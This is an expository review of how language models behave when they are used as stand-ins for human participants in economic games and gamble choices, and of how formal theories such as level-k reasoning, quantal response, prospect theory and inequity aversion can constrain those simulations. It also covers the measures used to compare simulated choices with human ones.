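# Constraining Language-Model Simulations of Human Decisions with Formal Cognitive Models

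## Games, simulated players and formal models of human choice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text from a vast amount of human writing. That writing records much about how people bargain and choose, so economists and psychologists have begun to use the models as stand-ins for people. Instead of recruiting a few hundred volunteers, a researcher gives the experiment's instructions to a model many times and treats the replies as data. The replies are often more rational or more alike than human ones, or fail to change with experience. One remedy is to tie the simulation to a formal theory of choice, meaning an equation or a step-by-step rule for how people decide. Researchers write the theory into the model's instructions, train the model further on records of human choices, or keep the theory's equations and use a neural network to set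 the numbers in them. How well this works matters to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because it needs models of the people who judge and use those systems.

Language models can choose very differently from people, even in a simple game. In one such game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave these rules 1,000 times to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and it asked for 19 in 87 percent of the runs. Of 108 students who had played for real money in Tel Aviv, 12 percent asked for 19. Most of the others asked for 17 or 18, and some asked for less, down to 11.

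### From language model to simulated participant

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. It scores every possible next fragment, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a fragment from them. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely fragment. At 1, it draws in proportion to the probabilities, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Each run normally has no memory of earlier runs, so 1,000 runs at temperature 1 (the setting Manning and Horton used) give 1,000 independent answers and show how often the model gives each possible answer.

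The prompt is the text the researcher gives the model. A baseline agent is a model given only the rules of the task, and the 87 percent figure comes from one of these. A simulated participant is a model also instructed to answer as a person taking part in the experiment would, often a person of a stated kind, such as a cautious saver of sixty. Adding such a description, or a theory or a number, to the prompt is called conditioning. Unlike fine-tuning, conditioning does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training.

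Running one prompt a thousand times does not simulate a thousand different people, because every answer is drawn from the same distribution. In a human sample, the variation comes largely from differences between people. Raising the temperature makes the model's answers more varied, but not necessarily in the way human answers vary. Many simulations therefore use a mixture of personas, each with its own prompt and share of the runs.

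A prompt chosen because it reproduces human data from one game may fail in another. Manning and Horton illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Suppose that people with $20 to divide give away between $6 and $9. The instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will reproduce the data perfectly, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The instruction "you are self-interested but fair" may fit the first game just as well and has some chance of working in the second. Holding back half of the data as a test, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not distinguish the two prompts, because both halves come from the same $20 game. A theory of choice narrows the search to prompts that have some reason to work in other settings. The theory may be wrong, so it matters what each candidate theory predicts.

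### The 11–20 game and its equilibrium

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the 11–20 Money Request Game so that a player's choice would reveal how far the player had reasoned. Two players, who cannot talk to each other, simultaneously request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels. Winning this bonus costs the other player nothing, so kindness and spite do not affect the choice.

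The standard prediction in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. According to Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, this prediction assumes that players' beliefs about one another are correct and that each player responds optimally to those beliefs.

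No pair of fixed numbers satisfies both assumptions here, because the best reply to any number above 11 is one less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. The equilibrium therefore has to be mixed, with each player randomising over several numbers. A request of 20 always brings exactly 20 shekels, since it can never earn the bonus. Players randomise only among requests that are worth the same to them, so every number in use must be worth 20 on average. For 19 to be worth 20, it must earn the bonus one time in twenty, so 5 percent of players must choose 20. For 18 to be worth 20, 10 percent must choose 19. By the same reasoning, 15 percent choose 18, 20 percent choose 17 and 25 percent choose 16. The remaining 25 percent choose 15, and a request of 14 is then worth only 19, so nobody makes it.

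In equilibrium, half of the students would have chosen 15 or 16, but only 7 percent did. The mismatch is clearer in the "cycle" version of the game, where a player also earns the bonus by asking for 20 when the other asks for 11. Equilibrium players never ask for 11, so the equilibrium does not change, yet the share of students choosing 19 rose from 12 percent to 47 percent. In the "costless" version, any request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus the possible bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing more, and 40 percent of students chose 19.

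### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning supposes that people start from a simple choice and reason a few steps away from it, so their beliefs need not be correct. A level-0 player follows a plain rule without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the 11–20 game, a level-0 player requests the maximum, 20 shekels. A level-1 player expects the opponent to request 20 and so requests 19, which would bring 39 shekels including the 20-shekel bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. A level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, for a total of 38, and a level-3 player expects 18 and requests 17, for 37. At each level above 0, the player gives up one more guaranteed shekel for a chance at the bonus.

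A player need not be sure of the opponent's choice for these requests to be best. Arad and Rubinstein calculate that 18 is the best request for anyone who thinks more than 52.5 percent of the others will choose 19, whatever the rest choose. The level-1 choice also depends little on what one assumes about level 0. Against an opponent who is equally likely to pick any of the ten numbers, a request of 19 earns an average of 21 shekels (19 plus a tenth of the 20-shekel bonus), and no other request averages more than 20.

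Seventy-four percent of the students chose 17, 18 or 19. These choices alone would not prove that they had reasoned in steps, since every number in the game is the level-k choice for some k, and a person can arrive at 17 by guessing. Arad and Rubinstein therefore asked the students to explain their choices in writing afterwards. Almost all who had picked 18 or 19 described step-by-step reasoning, as did 77 percent of those who had picked 17. Students often called choices from 11 to 16 guesses, and only one described 16 as a fourth step. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found the same shallow reasoning and saw little change when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, their players came closer to equilibrium, though in their words "perhaps coincidentally". Hurried guesses can fall on the same numbers that people would choose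 after several steps of reasoning.

An older game, the beauty contest, produced much of the early evidence for reasoning in steps. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 67, so naming a higher number makes no sense. If everybody sees this, naming more than 45 makes no sense either, and repeating the argument leads to zero, the only Nash equilibrium.

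Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the beauty contest for a prize of 20 German marks. When the fraction was two thirds, nobody guessed zero in the first round, and the average guess was about 37. Her account starts from 50, the middle of the range, and multiplies by two thirds at each step, which gives 33, 22 and 15. Whether the fraction was two thirds or one half, almost half of the first guesses were close to the first or second step, and few fell between them. Still, the beauty contest identifies a player's step less precisely than the 11–20 game does, because a player who is only fairly confident that the others are one step behind should move the guess towards theirs, and the result may not be near any step.

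### The cognitive hierarchy

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) assume that each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, but overlooks anyone who thinks as far ahead or further. A level-3 player therefore expects to meet players at levels 0, 1 and 2. It would be odd for such a player to believe that everyone else is exactly at level 2, because someone who has worked through levels 0 and 1 might expect some people to stop there.

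The model needs a rule for level 0 and a set of proportions. Level 0 picks every option with equal chance. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter τ, the average number of steps:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Camerer and colleagues found an average level between 1 and 2 in most of nearly 100 games, and they suggest assuming 1.5 for an unstudied game. At 1.5, 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1, 25 percent at level 2, 13 percent at level 3 and 5 percent at level 4. A level-k player assumes that all other players are at levels below k, and estimates the share at each of those levels by scaling up the actual shares so that they add to one.

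In the 11–20 game, a level-1 player faces a purely random opponent and requests 19, as before. A level-2 player believes that 40 percent of opponents are random and 60 percent are level 1. Since a tenth of the random opponents also request 19, the level-2 player expects 64 percent of all opponents to do so. A request of 18 is therefore worth 18 + 0.64 × 20 = 30.8 shekels, far more than any other request, so the level-2 player requests 18, as before.

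The two theories first make different predictions at level 3. A level-3 player believes that about 28 percent of opponents are at level 0, 41 percent at level 1 and 31 percent at level 2. Including the level-0 players who choose these numbers at random, the player expects 44 percent of opponents to request 19 and 34 percent to request 18. A request of 18 is then worth 18 + 0.44 × 20, or about 26.8 shekels, and a request of 17 about 23.8. The level-3 player therefore requests 18, whereas level-k theory predicts 17. A level-4 player also requests 18, which is worth a tenth of a shekel more than 17. Level 5 is the first level at which players switch to 17, and players at that level or above make up less than 2 percent of the population.

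| Number requested | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k type | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 (%) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 45 | 36 | 2 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

With τ at 1.5, the hierarchy therefore puts about 4 percent of players on 17, the number the students chose most often. This error is due as much to the value of τ as to the theory. Arad and Rubinstein estimated τ at 2.36 from their own data. That value implies more deeper thinkers, so level-3 players switch from 18 to 17, where their expected payoff is 26.4 shekels instead of 26.0. The switch happens at a τ of about 2.26. A value of τ that fits well on average across many games can thus miss the most common choice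 in a particular game.

The students' explanations showed no sign of hierarchy reasoning, though Arad and Rubinstein allow that someone who writes "most people will choose 19" may also expect a few people to choose 20 without mentioning them. Camerer and colleagues prefer to assume that players expect a mixture of lower-level opponents, for a more theoretical reason. In their model, players who think further ahead have more accurate beliefs because they leave fewer people out of account. In level-k theory, players at higher levels have less accurate beliefs. A level-6 player, for example, believes that everyone else is at level 5, when hardly anyone is.

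### Quantal response

Both theories keep the other half of the Nash assumptions, that every player above level 0 makes the best reply to their beliefs without error. Such a player always picks the better option, whether it pays ten shekels more or only a tenth of a shekel more. Real choices are noisier. People misread, miscalculate and get bored, and they do so more often when little is at stake.

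Quantal response puts the noise into the theory. Better options are chosen more often, but not always. For a choice between two options A and B the usual formula, in the notation of Zhu and colleagues, is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU is the expected utility of an option, its value averaged over what the opponent might do, and η is the player's precision. Suppose the level-3 player in the last example can choose only between the two leading requests, 18 with an expected utility of 26.8 shekels and 17 with 23.8. The difference is 3, so with η at 0.5 the probability of choosing 18 is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 percent. With η at zero the player is equally likely to choose either request, and with η at 2 the player chooses 18 more than 99 percent of the time. Because η multiplies an amount of money, its size can't be interpreted without knowing the currency.

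McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this into a full theory of games by adding that players know about the noise in one another's choices. In a quantal response equilibrium, players' noisy responses to the choice probabilities they expect produce those same probabilities. As the noise shrinks to zero, the prediction approaches a Nash equilibrium. Players in this model have accurate beliefs but respond imperfectly, whereas players in the cognitive hierarchy model respond optimally to beliefs that may be wrong. The two departures from standard theory can be combined, and Zhu and colleagues start with a level-k player who responds noisily.

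Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the noise, a quantal response equilibrium can account for any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type. A good fit alone is then no evidence for the theory. This objection applies less to the formula above, which fixes the shape of the noise and leaves only η free. It is weaker still when the researcher estimates η in one game and keeps that value in the next.

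### Prospect theory

The theories so far concern what people believe about each other, but many decisions involve only chance and no opponent. The standard account of these decisions is expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, collected choices that violate this theory. For example, people give too little weight to merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones, which makes them cautious when one option is a sure gain.

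Their alternative changes both parts of the multiplication. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth it would leave them with. And they treat a probability as if it were larger or smaller than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and gave it the form in common use. With the median parameters they found in their human subjects, as *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) lists them before measuring GPT-4o by the same yardstick, the value of an outcome x is

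v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for a loss

and the weight that a person gives to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The exponent 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity, so a gain of 200 feels only about 1.84 times as good as a gain of 100. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion, which means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. For gains, a 1 percent chance is treated as about 5.5 percent, and a 90 percent chance as about 71 percent.

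Together the two functions produce a fourfold pattern, which Tversky and Kahneman confirmed in a new experiment. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely. Both tendencies reverse when the probabilities are small, so the same person may buy a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. The 1992 version applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least 50, while the older version applied them to each outcome separately. Under the older version, a person could in principle prefer a gamble that was plainly worse. This change makes no difference for a gamble with one gain and one loss, which is the case below.

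Suppose a fair coin flip wins a person 15 or loses them 10. The expected value is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = +2.5, so someone who cares only about the average should accept. With a loss aversion of 2.25 and no other distortion, the loss of 10 counts as 22.5, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 22.5 = −3.75 and the person declines. They would accept only if the prize exceeded 22.5. Restoring the exponents and probability weights changes the value to about −3.2, which is still negative, so loss aversion alone is enough to explain the refusal. An AI system that took the refusal as proof that the person dislikes the prize, or thinks the coin is crooked, would draw the wrong conclusion about them.

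### Inequity aversion

Some choices depend on how much the other person gets. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. In experiments, most offers are between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and responders often reject low offers.

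In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that a single addition to ordinary self-interest could explain this along with much else. With two players, the utility of player i, who receives x_i while the other receives x_j, is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here α measures how much it bothers a person to have less than the other, and β how much it bothers them to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 a player who is ahead is just indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. (The letters have nothing to do with the exponents of prospect theory, which often go by the same names.)

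Suppose a responder with α = 1 is offered 2 dollars out of 10. Accepting is worth 2 − (8 − 2) = −4 and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects the offer. The same responder would accept any offer above 3.33 dollars. People differ in α and β, and in Fehr and Schmidt's account the outcome depends heavily on which people interact. Under some rules, one selfish player is enough to make a whole group of fair-minded people act selfishly. A simulation that gives every participant the same average α would miss this effect.

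### Measuring how closely a simulation matches people

A simulation can easily match the average human choice while getting the distribution of choices wrong. The students in the 11–20 game requested 17.1 shekels on average, close to the Nash equilibrium prediction of 16.75, but the equilibrium puts half of all players on two numbers that hardly anybody chose. A simulator that always answered 17 would come even closer to the students' average. Researchers therefore want distributional fidelity, a match with the whole spread of human choices, and they use several measures of it.

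Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of human to simulated frequency for each answer, weighting each answer by how often people gave it. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the simulation gives less probability to what people did. It becomes infinite if people ever give an answer to which the simulation assigned zero probability. This happens often with equilibrium predictions, so Manning and Horton assume that players follow the equilibrium 80 percent of the time and pick at random otherwise.

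Wasserstein distance measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into another, counted as the share of answers moved times how far they move. If half of the answers have to shift by two shekels, the distance is 1. For numerical answers, this equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the share of answers at or below each number. Manning and Horton minimised a difference of this kind when they fitted their own agents to the students.

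The two measures can give conflicting results, as a calculation from the students' choices shows. The last row of the table is a hypothetical simulator that answers 19 in 87 percent of runs and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine numbers.

| Prediction | Average | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 every time | 17.0 | 1.34 | infinite |
| Nash equilibrium with 20 percent random play | 16.5 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
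| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 17.8 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| A fair ten-sided die | 15.5 | 1.72 | 0.54 |
| 19 in 87 percent of runs | 18.5 | 1.49 | 1.98 |

The simulator that keeps answering 19 scores better than the die on Wasserstein distance, because 19 is close to 17 and 18. It scores far worse on KL divergence, because it was very confident and often wrong. Both rankings are valid, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Closeness matters if the simulated numbers are used to estimate an experiment's cost. But if the purpose is to learn which kinds of reasoning occur in a population, a simulator that rules most of them out is of little use, however close its most common answer is.

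Both measures need a human distribution to compare with, and sometimes there is none. Manning and Horton also tested their agents on 1,500 different games with about three people in each, far too few to estimate a distribution for each game. A likelihood ratio can still be used, because it compares the probabilities that two models gave to the choice a person actually made. If one model gave that choice 30 percent and the other 15, the ratio is 2 in favour of the first. The ratios are averaged over people using logarithms, so that a ratio of 2 and a ratio of one half average to 1. The measure is closely related to KL divergence. In the table, the KL divergences of the die and the simulator stuck on 19 differ by 1.44, and e^1.44 is about 4.2, so the die gave the students' real choices 4.2 times as much probability on average.

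A likelihood ratio ranks two models but does not show whether either predicts human choices well. To measure how well a theory predicts them, Zhu and colleagues use completeness, a scale on which random guessing scores zero and a flexible neural network trained on a large body of human choices scores 100 percent. A theory's score is the share of the accuracy gap between the two that it closes. A better network, or more data to train it on, would therefore lower every theory's score.

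## How language models play when simply asked to act as people

The simplest way to simulate a person is to give a model an experiment's instructions, sometimes with a line such as "respond as if you are human", and record its answer. The prompt contains no theory of choice. How the answers differ from people's depends on the task. Models that reason in writing before they answer choose between gambles almost as a calculator would. In the 11–20 game, most models available in early 2024 reasoned less deeply than student players did. In bargaining, several models from 2025 offered strangers about twice as much as people did under the same instructions.

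### Choosing between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models from 2024 with people choosing between two gambles. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The human choices came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback.

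Each prompt described two gambling machines by their payoffs and probabilities. In one task the model predicted which machine a person would choose, in another it estimated the percentage of people choosing each machine, and in a third it made the choice itself. The model either answered directly or first worked through the problem after the instruction "Let's think step by step". Liu and colleagues compared the answers with the human choices and with the rational rule of always choosing the machine with the higher expected value. The table gives the correlations for the first task, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

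| Predictions by | With expected value, direct | With expected value, step by step | With people, direct | With people, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated 0.48 with expected value. The error figures published with these correlations imply that GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted the option with the higher expected value in about 97 percent of the problems, while the human majority chose it in about 74 percent. Results were similar in the other two tasks. When GPT-4o reasoned and then chose as a participant, its choices correlated 0.93 with expected value, and its estimated percentages correlated 0.85.

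The reasoned answers were also too uniform. In a trial on 1,000 problems, repeated runs gave the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 0.7, so a simulated group of 15 people would have been unanimous, whereas real groups usually split. GPT-4o's all-or-nothing predictions missed the true share of people choosing each option by about 40 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that predicting an even split every time would have missed by only about 22 points. That constant prediction couldn't distinguish one problem from another, though, which is why the correlations matter too.

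Direct answers were less rational, but their errors differed from people's. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. According to the best-fitting theory, the model mostly used the probabilities as stated and ignored them in a minority of cases. The same theory fitted to human choices gives the S-shaped distortion of probabilities familiar from prospect theory.

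Specifying the person's age and sex did little to make GPT-4o's predictions more human-like. Its reasoned predictions correlated between 0.96 and 0.97 with expected value whether the prompt described a woman of 18 to 35 or a man of 65 to 85. When the prompt described a monkey instead, that correlation fell to 0.87, and the predictions came closer to real human choices (0.63, against 0.53 to 0.55 for the human descriptions). Some of the excess rationality may come from the prompts, which encouraged calculation by describing people choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received".

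### Inferring what a person likes

Liu and colleagues also reversed the task, giving the model someone's choice and asking it to infer that person's preferences. They used 47 choices from an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues (2017), in which people ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. Someone who takes a bag holding only an X candy over a bag holding two other candies must like X quite a lot. If there was only one bag to take, the choice reveals nothing. In a second version the items were electric shocks. Almost anybody would take one shock to avoid two, so that choice is only weak evidence of a preference for X.

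Psychologists model such inferences in two steps. The observer first assumes that the chooser follows the quantal response formula, here with the precision set to 1 and U standing for the summed utility of the items in a bag:

p(choice | utilities) = exp(U of the chosen bag) / sum of exp(U) over all bags

The observer then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies this probability by how plausible the utilities were beforehand and rescales the result:

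p(utilities | choice) ∝ p(choice | utilities) × p(utilities)

Ranking the 47 candy choices by the average utility of X under the second formula gives an order that correlates at 0.98 with the human ranking. So people interpret others as rational choosers with a little noise.

GPT-4 Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each model compare all 1,081 pairs. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without that reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

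The same model thus predicts human choices badly but interprets them much as people do. These results are compatible because people also overestimate one another's rationality. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to indifferent towards risk than they really are. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices13k answers, so it remains unclear whether GPT-4o predicts them worse than an ordinary person would. The 0.97 measures agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the chooser (a problem for any AI system that learns what people want from what they do). People's tendency to overestimate rationality also suggests why an over-rational simulation can look convincing to readers who judge it by eye.

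### Guessing games

Early models hardly reasoned about other players. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in a three-player beauty contest, where the target was two thirds of the average. Fifty is the starting point in Nagel's account, before any step of reasoning. Lu (2025) likewise found in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* that simulated players reasoned at level 0 to 1, below human subjects.

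Later models, and especially "reasoning models", do much better. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for this. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three standard models, using 100 independent answers from each. Kader and Lee fitted the cognitive hierarchy to the answers and estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps.

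| Model | Target: 2/3 of the average | Target: 1/2 of the average | Target: 4/3 of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (standard) | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 (standard) | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
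| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

These estimates are fragile. The human estimate in the first column is zero, even though it comes from Nagel's data, in which almost half of the guesses were close to her first or second step. The ordering of the models is more informative than the values. With a target of half the average, all three reasoning models rank above people and all three standard models.

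A two-player version of the game shows a larger difference between models and people. With a target of two thirds, the lower of two different numbers always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever the opponent does. People often miss this, and their estimated τ was 0. With a τ of 7.09, o1-preview played almost exactly as a fully rational player would. It therefore played better than people but was a poor stand-in for a human participant.

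Prompts for such games can contain conflicting instructions. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt for a two-player beauty contest begins "Please act as a human player", then tells the model to maximise its earnings and think carefully. A model that answers zero has followed most of that prompt, and it isn't clear that a more human answer would have followed it better.

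The results differ in the 11–20 game. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the rules 1,000 times to each of eight models between February and April 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3. All except GPT-3.5 tended to request 20 or 19, the choices of level 0 and level 1, whereas the students most often chose 17. GPT-3.5 spread its requests over the whole range, more widely than people do. Every model's distribution differed significantly from the human one. Manning and Horton's GPT-4o also tended to request 19.

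The models also differed from students in how they responded to rule changes. In the cycle version, where a request of 20 can also earn a bonus, students moved strongly towards 19. Claude 3 Sonnet also moved to 19, but GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers in either the cycle version or the costless version. A simulation that does not respond to a rule change is of little use for predicting the effect of that change.

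Gao and colleagues then tried many of the usual ways to make the models' answers more human-like. Telling the models to play as a human or as a rational player changed their answers, and so did translating the rules into Chinese, Spanish or German, but neither reliably made them more human-like. The role instruction led GPT-3.5 to concentrate on depths of reasoning that are rare among people. Personas built from the demographic details of 143 real respondents did not make the answers more varied or human-like. When the models were shown three sample answers, they mostly copied them. Giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper brought their answers closer to the students', but they were still significantly different. Only a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on the students' choices and explanations matched them, and everything in that test had been in its training data.

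The models' explanations suggest several separate failures. Claude 3 Opus justified high requests as fairer to the opponent, though winning the bonus takes nothing from the opponent. GPT-4 cited an aversion to losses, yet its choices stayed the same in the costless version, where the size of the loss is fixed. Both Claude models sometimes misread the rules and tried to earn the bonus by asking for one shekel more than the opponent. Such explanations are weak evidence about what produced an answer, but a misread rule is a clear error that researchers can check for.

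Reasoning models had mixed results in this game. In Kader and Lee's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched or exceeded the students' depth of reasoning, but Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and o1-preview often gave level-0 or seemingly random answers, even though o1-preview had been the strongest player in the beauty contest.

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found this unevenness on a larger scale, with 22 models and 13 games. They estimated τ, the depth of reasoning, using a model that combines the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response, so that players who think further ahead also make fewer errors. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in a competitive game and 0.14 in a game that mixed competition with cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in that competitive game and 3.55 in a cooperative one. Asking for step-by-step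 reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperative one. A model's depth of reasoning in one game is therefore of little use in predicting how it will play another.

### Offers in the ultimatum and dictator games

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models as proposers. The human data came from an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, in which villagers in northeast India divided sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues kept the original instructions and added the line "Respond to the following prompt as if you are human". They also wrote a dictator version, in which the recipient can't reject the offer, so someone who wants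 to keep as much as possible should give less.

| Proposer | Released | Average ultimatum offer (% of the sum) | Gave less in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 45 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 38 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 37 | no |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 34 | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 28 | yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 23 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 20 | yes |
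| People | | 19 | not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 2025 | 6 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2 | no |

The human average of 19 percent is well below the usual 40 to 50 percent. Andersen and colleagues had explained to participants that a responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, so the smallest offer would earn the proposer most. GPT-5.1's 45 percent is within the usual range but far from what these participants offered. DeepSeek-R1 went to the other extreme, most often offering a single rupee.

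Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human average almost exactly, but the share it offered moved up and down as the sum grew, whereas people offered a smaller share. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its share steadily, but its offers were about a tenth of the human ones.

Polachek and colleagues also repeated the instruction to respond as a human just before the model answered. Seven of the ten models became more generous. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already offered more than people did, so this change moved them further from the human data. The word "human" seems to have cued generosity regardless of what the people in this experiment had done.

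### Reasoning models, conversational models and two kinds of question

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 newer models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and how the prompt presented the odds. The models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of a player who always maximises expected value. The correlations for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 0.5.

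Neither group resembled people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human sample, at 0.42. People correlated only 0.14 with the maximising player, far below the 0.48 in choices13k. This is probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. With only three pairs, the exact figures depend heavily on that selection.

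The conversational models were a little closer to people overall, but partly for the wrong reasons. Their choices changed markedly with the order of the options and with gain or loss framing. People were more like the reasoning models in both respects. People's choices also varied much more than any model's, splitting on problems where a model gave nearly the same answer in every run.

When a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes replaced the stated odds, people moved towards expected value while the models moved away from it, the conversational ones dramatically. A simulation that looks acceptable when the prompt states the probabilities may therefore fail when the simulated person has to infer them from examples.

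Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, instead distinguish questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. A preference question asks what somebody would choose, and has a human-like answer that violates expected utility theory. A belief question asks for a judgement of fact or probability, and has a correct answer. They test an older model, a newer small model and a newer large model from each of four families, twelve in all. The models date from 2023 and 2024, although the latest draft of the paper is from January 2026.

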